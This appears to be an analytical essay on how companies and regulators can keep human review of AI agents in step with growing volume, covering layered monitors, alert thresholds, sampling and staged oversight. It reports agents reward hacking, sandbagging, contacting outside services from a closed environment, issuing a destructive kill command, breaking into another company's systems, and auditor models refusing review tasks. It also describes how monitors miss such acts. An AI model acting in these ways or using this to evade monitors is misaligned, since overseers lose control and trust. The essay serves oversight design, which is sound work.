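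OpenAI's October 2026 description starts with layer 0, the activation probes. These are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally while it produces text. They can require little extra computation because the model has already done most of what they need. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect, efficiently and in real time, when a model is cheating to score well on a task. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's classifiers check every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step.

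The next layers, 1 to 3, are the reviewing model, the investigative agent and the automated investigation. According to SecurityWeek's August account of the system, automated investigators examined an agent's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. Urgent alerts page the security staff.

A single AI reviewer would produce too many false alarms to send its results straight to people. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models as auditors on agent records that people had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless records, the best ones caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. At that rate, ten million harmless runs would produce 500,000 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such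 auditors are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuitable for catching nearly every case.

Several layers can bring the number down. The proportions below are invented for illustration and are not OpenAI's. They assume that ten million runs include 100 harmful ones and that each layer misses 10% of the harmful runs that reach it.

| Layer | Runs examined | Share passed on | Harmful runs passed on |
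|---|---|---|---|
| 0: probes | 10,000,000 | 1% | 90 |
| 1: reviewing model | 100,000 | 10% | 81 |
| 2: investigative agent | 10,000 | 10% | 73 |
| 3: automated investigation | 1,000 | 20% | 66 |
| People | 200 | | |

People would examine only 200 runs, and a third of them would be harmful. That high hit rate doesn't account for the 34 harmful runs filtered out before human review. The probes would have removed ten of those, so a better investigative agent could not find them.

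Each layer also has its own capacity limit. If the reviewing model had only enough computing power to examine 50,000 runs, the probes' threshold would have to rise until they passed on half as many. If people could examine only 100 runs, the last investigation would have to pass on fewer. A shortage at one layer therefore changes the threshold at the layer before it, so anyone checking the system would need to see all four thresholds.

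A company can buy more computing more easily than it can find more trained people. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that OpenAI needs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That is expensive, but if the figure stays at 20%, the automated checks grow as fast as the agents' activity. No company can count on growing its staff of trained human investigators 4.6-fold a year.

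OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents include only failures that somebody noticed. An audit has to include a random sample of runs that nothing flagged in order to find harm that every layer missed. Such harm may be so rare that a small sample contains none.

### Where people enter

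The layers can bring a problem to a person quickly, but the person may still need a long time to decide. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a closed training environment sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes after that. The work stopped two and a half hours later, 日本時事新聞 reports, so most of the delay came after a person was involved.

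OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If monitoring detects that a model in the closed environment has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. This is a sensible use of automation because wrongly stopping a training job wastes some computing time, whereas two more hours of unauthorised access could be far worse. A person can investigate after the work has stopped, so the length of the investigation matters much less.

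In other cases, the user is the person brought in to review. OpenAI expects employees who use Codex to run Auto-Review, which judges potentially dangerous operations and sends them back to the user. The monitor that follows a whole run also hands paused sessions to the user. OpenAI made the monitor's first version deliberately cautious, but the number of interruptions users had to deal with created pressure to adjust it. OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less, aiming not to weaken the safeguard. The company reports no serious evasion in the first several weeks after it restored access.

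When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop in its container. It did little damage because it timed out before it could run, and a rating based on expected harm might have been higher.

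### Alert counts and reviewer numbers

OpenAI's monitoring was simpler in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read agents' reasoning and actions after their sessions had ended, and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of agent runs. At an hour per alert, reviewing all 1,000 would take one full-time employee about 25 weeks.

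A shortage of reviewers therefore can't explain why there weren't more alerts, unless somebody had set the monitor to produce roughly that many. Agents may have misbehaved very rarely, or the monitor may have missed a lot. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, but employees report only what they notice. It also said just under 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. Out of tens of millions of runs, that could be tens of thousands, many more than raised an alert.

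Alert counts from the October system can't be compared with those from March, because probes that run during a session, extra investigations and new thresholds would all change the number even if the agents behaved as before. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company also uses its monitoring of internal deployment to measure how well its models behave. Raising a threshold to reduce reviewers' workload lowers the number of alerts, which can make the models appear to have improved.

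The gap between what software flags and what people read is larger at Anthropic, where people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Reviewing all 100,000 would take 250 full-time employees at six minutes per transcript, or 2,500 at an hour each. A large company could employ 250 people for this, but probably not 2,500.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous AI capabilities, proposed in 2025 that an automated monitor read a model's written reasoning. It doesn't give the number of alerts or the number of people who examine them.

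No lab appears to have explained how its thresholds relate to the number of reviewers it employs. Anthropic comes closest with auto mode, because it publishes the misses that result from reducing false alarms. But fewer false alarms save time for Claude Code's users, and the figures don't show how Anthropic decides which 50 transcripts its own staff read. To understand that, an outsider would need to know how many reviewer hours the lab has, whether anyone changes the thresholds when the queue grows, and what happens to alerts that nobody reaches.

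### One blind spot across every agent

If a classifier wrongly treats one kind of command as safe, it may do so for every agent it checks. People are less consistent, so some may catch a harmful command that others miss. For example, a misleading instruction might lead many agents to attempt the same harmful command, and the classifier might pass it every time. If a different user reviewed each attempt and had a 5% chance of noticing the harm, users would have a 64% chance of stopping at least one of the first 20 attempts and a 95% chance of stopping at least one of the first 60 or so.

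Stopping one attempt protects other developers only if someone else learns about it. A developer who refuses a strange command usually goes back to work, and the next developer gets the same prompt. A company could fix this by collecting refusals centrally and looking for repeated ones, which takes very little reviewer time.

The commands that auto mode's classifier missed were generally harder for people to catch too. Anthropic's testers stopped about 5% of them, compared with about 15% of the commands the classifier caught.

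Human reviewers have missed so many harmful actions in tests that automated review would need a very large blind spot to be worse overall. Of the company's 40 harmful actions a day, a classifier that misses 17% would let about seven through. People who performed like Anthropic's testers would let about 35 through. Careful specialists would do much better, but there are too few of them to read 80,000 actions.

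Comparing error counts can be misleading if the classifier's blind spot covers the most expensive actions. If one of its seven misses destroys a $500,000 database, that loss alone exceeds the $280,000 that people's 28 extra mistakes would have cost at $10,000 each. This is a good reason to keep a person's approval for irreversible actions that could cause very large losses, whatever their automated score, and to let software handle the rest.

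The problem is harder when the reviewer is similar to the agent it reviews. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to rely heavily on AI to read them. Hall and Thompson recount that METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR also acknowledged that its analysis would not have held up if the AI reviewers had been deceptive.

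The analysis cost about $400,000 in model use, or around $300 per transcript, ignoring the other files METR examined. That is expensive compared with a $4 review, but human reading was not a realistic alternative, because a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, which would cost $2,000 at $40 an hour.

Auto mode reduces this risk by keeping the agent's explanations from the classifier. But the classifier is a Claude model checking another Claude model, and Anthropic tuned it for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, not for an agent that pursues a goal of its own. OpenAI's monitors do read the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. An action-based check can catch dangerous actions when the reasoning seems innocent. Using both is better than running the same check twice, because they are less likely to fail together. OpenAI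 has also said it examines runs several times with different models, including older ones.

Some models may also unexpectedly refuse to review. When Hall and Thompson tried to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, both models refused to label the logs. A company that depends on one model for its first review needs a default for such refusals, just as it needs one for items that time out in a human queue. If the default is to allow the action, a change in the reviewing model could suddenly remove much of the company's oversight.

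Research on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their developers, reserves limited human audits for the most suspicious work. An automated reviewer judges which work is suspicious, and its accuracy can change when the agents change, even if nobody alters the reviewer. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models were, and that further declines would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour. A company should therefore retest its reviewer whenever it changes the agents' model, rather than rely on the old miss rate to decide how few actions people need to check.

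## Ways to keep review in proportion to risk as volume grows

Automated review shortens the human queue but doesn't stop it growing. The classifier that flags about 353 of the company's 80,000 daily actions would flag about 3,530 if its agents took 800,000, and the company's eight reviewers could still examine only 400 a day. Several remedies could keep review in line with risk. Most look feasible at today's volume, so a better test is what each would require at ten times that volume.

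### Guaranteed review for the worst cases

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions, for final decisions in fields such as healthcare, and for behaviour outside an agent's usual pattern.

Guaranteeing these reviews takes more people as the number of actions they cover grows. Reviewing the company's 1,200 irreversible actions a day would already take 24 people, and at 800,000 actions a day it would take 240. A manager who can't hire them may narrow the definition instead, perhaps from "permanently deleting data" to "permanently deleting customer data". That has the same effect as raising the threshold, so the company should record changes to the definition too.

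Some classes of action grow much more slowly than overall agent activity. Outgoing emails probably increase with the number of agents, but database deletions are limited by the number of databases. A company with 40 live databases could probably promise to review every attempt to delete one, even if agent activity grew tenfold, unless a faulty agent kept trying.

Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT tickets into three tiers. An agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. If tickets rose tenfold in the same proportions, engineers would have to approve fixes for three times as many tickets as Dayos receives in total today, and handle a number equal to today's total by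 hand. Dayos may never face this, because internal tickets depend largely on the number of employees, but a company whose agents generate the work could.

Dayos assigned the tiers by asking how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. The answer to the last question depends on how much time reviewers have, as well as on the action. If a type of ticket moves towards full automation because review isn't realistic, the risk assessment partly reflects review capacity. It would be safer to let that answer move tickets only towards the tier that the agent isn't allowed to handle.

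### Letting the queue limit the agents

The company could instead let agents produce flagged actions only as fast as people can review them. This works well for a busy afternoon, but as a permanent response to tenfold growth, it would limit the company to 400 of the 3,530 flagged actions a day, or about 11%.

Work without flagged actions could continue, but there would be less of it than one might expect from a flag rate of 0.44%. If actions were flagged at random, a task of 100 actions would have a 36% chance of containing at least one flagged action, and a task of 500 actions would have an 89% chance. The limit would therefore affect long tasks most, and people increasingly give these to agents.

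Users notice the lost output from idle agents at once, but harm from a higher threshold may not appear for months, so users will press to raise the threshold. Someone who isn't responsible for the agents' output should make that decision. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. A shortage of reviewers then slows the agents even if nobody decides to impose a limit.

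### Paying for more reviewers

Reviewing all 3,530 flagged actions would take 71 people, up from eight, and cost about $14,000 a day. The cost per agent action would be 1.8 cents, the same as it would be at the present volume. If the extra actions are worth taking, most of them are probably worth that cost.

Recruitment is the harder problem. If hiring and training a reviewer takes three months and volume grows 4.6-fold a year, there will be 46% more work by the time the new reviewer starts. A company that hires for today's queue will always be short of reviewers, so it has to hire for forecast volume and accept that some reviewers may have too little to do if growth slows. When it works out how many people it needs, it also has to count only the hours in which they review well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running or high-stakes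 work, all of which raise the number of people needed.

The company could charge each review to the team that deployed the agent. At $4 a review, a team whose agents need 100 reviews a day would pay $400 a day, which might persuade it to build a proper test database. While reviewers are scarce, the charge should be closer to the implied price of a review, $32 in the earlier example, because one team's request takes the place of another's. The extra money could pay for recruitment.

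Charging for reviews also gives teams a reason to make their actions look safer than they are. Someone outside the team should therefore control the scores. The team shouldn't manage the reviewers either, even if it pays for them. Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the output is approved.

A regulator can make the company that deploys an AI pay for both review and any harm the AI causes. Utah did this when it allowed Nolla Health, a small healthcare company, to prescribe acne treatments with AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to have the expertise, money and capability to use the system responsibly, and makes it fully responsible for monitoring. Nolla's terms of service cannot exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's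 output. A company that has to pay for harm has its own reason to hire a reviewer whenever the review is worth more than it costs. U.S. Bank lacked that reason for years. But liability is a weak incentive for a company too poor to pay for the damage, so the requirement to have enough money matters too.

### Needing fewer reviews

Making the actions themselves less dangerous is the only remedy whose cost doesn't have to grow with volume. If the company adds backups that reduce the loss from a bad action from $10,000 to $500, the probability of a bad action needed to justify a $4 review rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100. The company can then review fewer actions because the risk has fallen, without skipping any review that is worth its cost.

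The backups could greatly shorten the review queue. In the earlier example, before the company used a classifier, 2,400 of the 80,000 actions had a chance of harm above 1 in 2,000 and 400 had one above 1 in 250. If the same pattern continued, about 180 would be above 1 in 100. Even at 800,000 actions a day, only about 1,800 would need review, fewer than the 2,400 at 80,000 actions without the backups. This assumes that the company can make every action cheap to undo and that somebody notices the damage in time. Neither will be true of every action, but the backups would still help where both are.

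Narrower permissions remove some risks. IMDA advises giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing those limits through access controls rather than written instructions. A coding agent with no credentials for the live database can't delete it, so reviewers don't need to check for that action. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, restricts agents built into suppliers' software to those suppliers' own systems by default.

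The Singapore bank OCBC uses agents to extract information from customers' financial documents and draft memos on the source of their wealth. The agents can't make decisions, and people have to approve the memos. The number of human checks therefore depends on the number of customers, so the review queue doesn't grow when the agents take more steps per memo. However, reviewing a finished memo is harder than approving one step.

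Reusing approvals also reduces the queue, though it carries more risk. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, a user's approval of a shell command can apply permanently to that command or project. The system is supposed to ask again if a later version looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, a developer approves a command for downloading documentation, and the command later reappears with a second command that writes an unexpected file. The saving lasts only if the software can recognise such changes, so approvals should cover a narrow set of commands.

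A sandbox can make it unnecessary to review most actions inside it, but a small weakness matters more as activity increases. If one action in ten million escapes the sandbox, the company would have an escape about every 125 days at its present volume and every 12 or 13 days at ten times that volume. At the higher volume, it would need to find and close the weakness ten times as fast to keep the number of escapes from rising. Agents also gain new tools, and each may create an untested way out.

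These controls can be a heavy burden on users. An agent without access to live systems can't repair them overnight, and separate permissions for every task take time to maintain. But most of the burden comes from setting up and changing systems, so ten times as many actions through the same tools need not mean ten times the work. A company that expects rapid growth should spend on these controls before it tries to hire hundreds of reviewers.

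### Random samples

Random sampling can find problems that the scores miss, and its power to find common faults doesn't decline with volume. If a fault affects a fraction f of actions and reviewers examine n at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty action is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

The total number of actions doesn't appear in the formula, provided the sample is a small part of it. With 1,000 reviews, the results are:

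| Actions affected by the fault | Chance that 1,000 reviews include one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 99.3% | 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 300,000 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the fault. The chance of finding the most common fault falls only to 98% if reviewers catch 80% of the faulty actions they see, but to 49% if they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. Reviewers therefore need to check the sample carefully, and it is small enough for a company to give them time to do so.

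Sampling is much weaker against rare faults, which do more harm as volume grows because they happen more often. A fault in one action per 100,000 would occur about once a day in a company with 100,000 actions a day, and ten times a day in one with a million. In either company, reviewing a sample of 1,000 actions would have a 1% chance of finding the fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 reviews, which would cost $1.2 million at $4 each.

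Counting the harmful actions a fault causes each day can also help. Ten a day are one in 10,000 actions at the lower volume and one in 100,000 at the higher. A fixed sample of 1,000 therefore has a 9.5% chance of finding the fault at the lower volume but only a 1% chance at the higher. Sampling 1% of all actions would keep the chance close to 10% at both volumes but would require ten times as many reviews at the higher volume. A company that keeps its sample fixed should know that it is accepting more undetected harm as it grows.

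A better choice of sample can recover much of this loss. Suppose the fault that affects one action in 100,000 occurs only in irreversible actions, which are 1.5% of the total. It then affects one irreversible action in 1,500. If reviewers take all 1,000 samples from that class, their chance of finding the fault rises from 1% to about 49%. But they would miss every fault elsewhere, so most of the sample should come from the classes where losses are largest and the rest from all actions.

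Every two weeks, a reviewer at Dayos audits a sample of the 60% of tickets that the company's agent closes alone, including the agent's recorded reasons and confidence. The delay is reasonable because every action the agent takes on these tickets is reversible. If payments were reviewed on the same schedule, the company would mostly discover errors after the money was lost.

### Utah's staged reduction

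A company with no record of how an AI performs can review everything at first, then review a smaller share as evidence of safety accumulates. Utah is testing this approach with Nolla Health's acne prescriptions. The one-year pilot began in October 2026 and is open to adults. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

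ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's own description, gives these stages:

| Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not given |

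ASCO AI in Oncology describes a single physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. In both accounts, approval before treatment is replaced by complete review after treatment, and then by sampling.

To reach the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. These requirements are the part most worth copying for AI agents, because under them a growing backlog doesn't justify less review and the company can't decide alone.

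Nolla has a strong financial reason to move past the first stage, since it charges patients from $4.99 a month and would probably lose money if it stayed there. If a physician costs $120 an hour and takes three minutes per prescription, each review costs $6. The first stage involves two reviews, so it costs $12 per prescription. Reviewing a 10% sample once would cost an average of 60 cents per prescription. These costs are only illustrative, but they show why it matters that someone outside the company decides when it moves on.

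The evidence from each stage is limited. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%. If physicians would accept only 90% of an AI's prescriptions, it would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in 100 cases. This risk seems acceptable for acne creams, especially because physicians continue to check every reported side effect. The same amount of evidence would be weak for an agent with access to a $500,000 database. If one in 2,000 of the agent's actions were harmful, it would still have a 78% chance of completing 500 actions without any harm.

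The agreement rate also depends on the physicians. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team overseeing the pilot, so at least one overseer has a tie to the company. Physicians could reduce bias toward the AI's choice by choosing a treatment before they see it. Independent physicians could also check some of the same cases.

Utah had already used similar stages for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes full review, then review soon after a prescription, then random samples, with each step conditional on demonstrated safety. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the first two stages at 250 and 1,000 patients. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead applies the 250 figure to renewals in each drug class, which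 would require much more review. The last stage samples about 10% of prescriptions.

Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This is mildly encouraging, since the company hadn't moved to lighter review simply because time had passed. Its early results came from a small sample reviewed by its own physicians, so they aren't enough to establish whether lighter review would be safe.

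Even with staged reduction, review work grows with volume. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would take 100 reviews. At 10,000 prescriptions, it would take 1,000. At either volume, a fault that affected ten prescriptions would have a 65% chance of appearing in the sample. Fixing the sample at 100 reviews would save physicians' time but reduce that chance to about 10% at the higher volume.

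Agents also change more often than most medical treatments. If a company completes the stages with one model and then switches to another, it has little direct evidence about the new one. It should return to an earlier stage for actions that could do serious harm, and decide in advance what other events would require this, because otherwise the amount of review can only go down.

### Signs that capacity is setting the threshold

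A company that adopts these remedies can still drift towards reviewing whatever its staff can manage. Several measurements would reveal this:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold history | The threshold rises when the queue grows | New backups have reduced the possible loss |
| Reviews per day | The number stays flat while agent activity varies | The risky work happens at a steady rate |
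| Time per review | It falls as the queue grows | Reviewers have better tools or easier cases |
| Expired items | A larger share runs out of time on busy days | An approval system failed |
| Tests just below the threshold | Harm is more common than the break-even rate | The sample was small |

The company needs to compare these figures because improving one can make another worse. Raising the threshold reduces the number of items that expire, and shortening reviews lets the threshold stay where it is. A team judged on only one figure could therefore improve it without making anyone safer.

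The threshold history should record who made each change, when and why. A good reason refers to the chance of harm, the possible loss, the reviewer's catch rate or the cost of a review. "Too many alerts" isn't enough unless someone has worked out how much loss the delay causes. The history must also cover changes to the scoring model, because if a new model gives the same actions lower scores, fewer will reach a person even though the threshold is still 50.

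IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It warns that few rejections may mean people are approving without thinking. But harmful actions are rare, so rejections would be few even with careful review. Changes over time are therefore more useful, particularly if rejections fall while the agents and their tasks stay the same.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers take longer over complicated actions and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. A reviewer who spends eight seconds on both a file rename and a payroll change probably isn't examining the payroll change. The researchers also recommend planting known errors, as Anthropic did in its permission study, and giving reviewers a break, another task or more training when they miss too many.

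If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. At $4 per review, the test costs $400, so a company could afford to repeat it every month.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measures tend to lose their value once people are judged by them. For example, a reviewer with a target of two minutes per review can leave the window open without reading. The company should use the figures mainly to adjust workloads and thresholds, and report them by team rather than by individual where it can. Reviewers who expect a slow day to count against them have a reason to hide the shortage of review capacity that the company is trying to find.

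### What the law asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act and Singapore's guidance both call for competent reviewers, but neither sets a ratio of reviewers to agent actions.

The AI Act's main duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and education. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

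Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specify a number of reviewers or a minimum time per decision, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. "Necessary support" should reasonably include enough time, since reviewers must read an output before they can interpret it, but courts have not yet decided how far this obligation extends.

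The Act does set a minimum number of reviewers in one case. Before anyone acts on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately verify it. Some uses in policing, migration and border control are exempt. Where the rule applies, ten times as many matches would require ten times as many checks.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Even after those dates, an ordinary coding agent will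 usually fall outside the high-risk rules, including when it deletes its user's database.

Singapore's framework is voluntary but deals directly with agents. IMDA published the current version in May 2026 and updated it in June. IMDA asks organisations to train reviewers in how agents typically fail, make sure reviewers know the subject, and audit whether their oversight still works. It warns that people who have an agent write software for them may lack the skill to review that software. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. Its advice on oversight sets no minimum number of reviewers or time per review.

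Each organisation decides for itself when its reviewers have too much to do. A regulator enforcing Article 26 could start by calculating how much time reviewers have for each case. If a hiring system sends 3,000 applications a day to four people, each with five hours for reviews, they have 24 seconds per application. The organisation would then have to explain how a reviewer could properly assess an application in that time.
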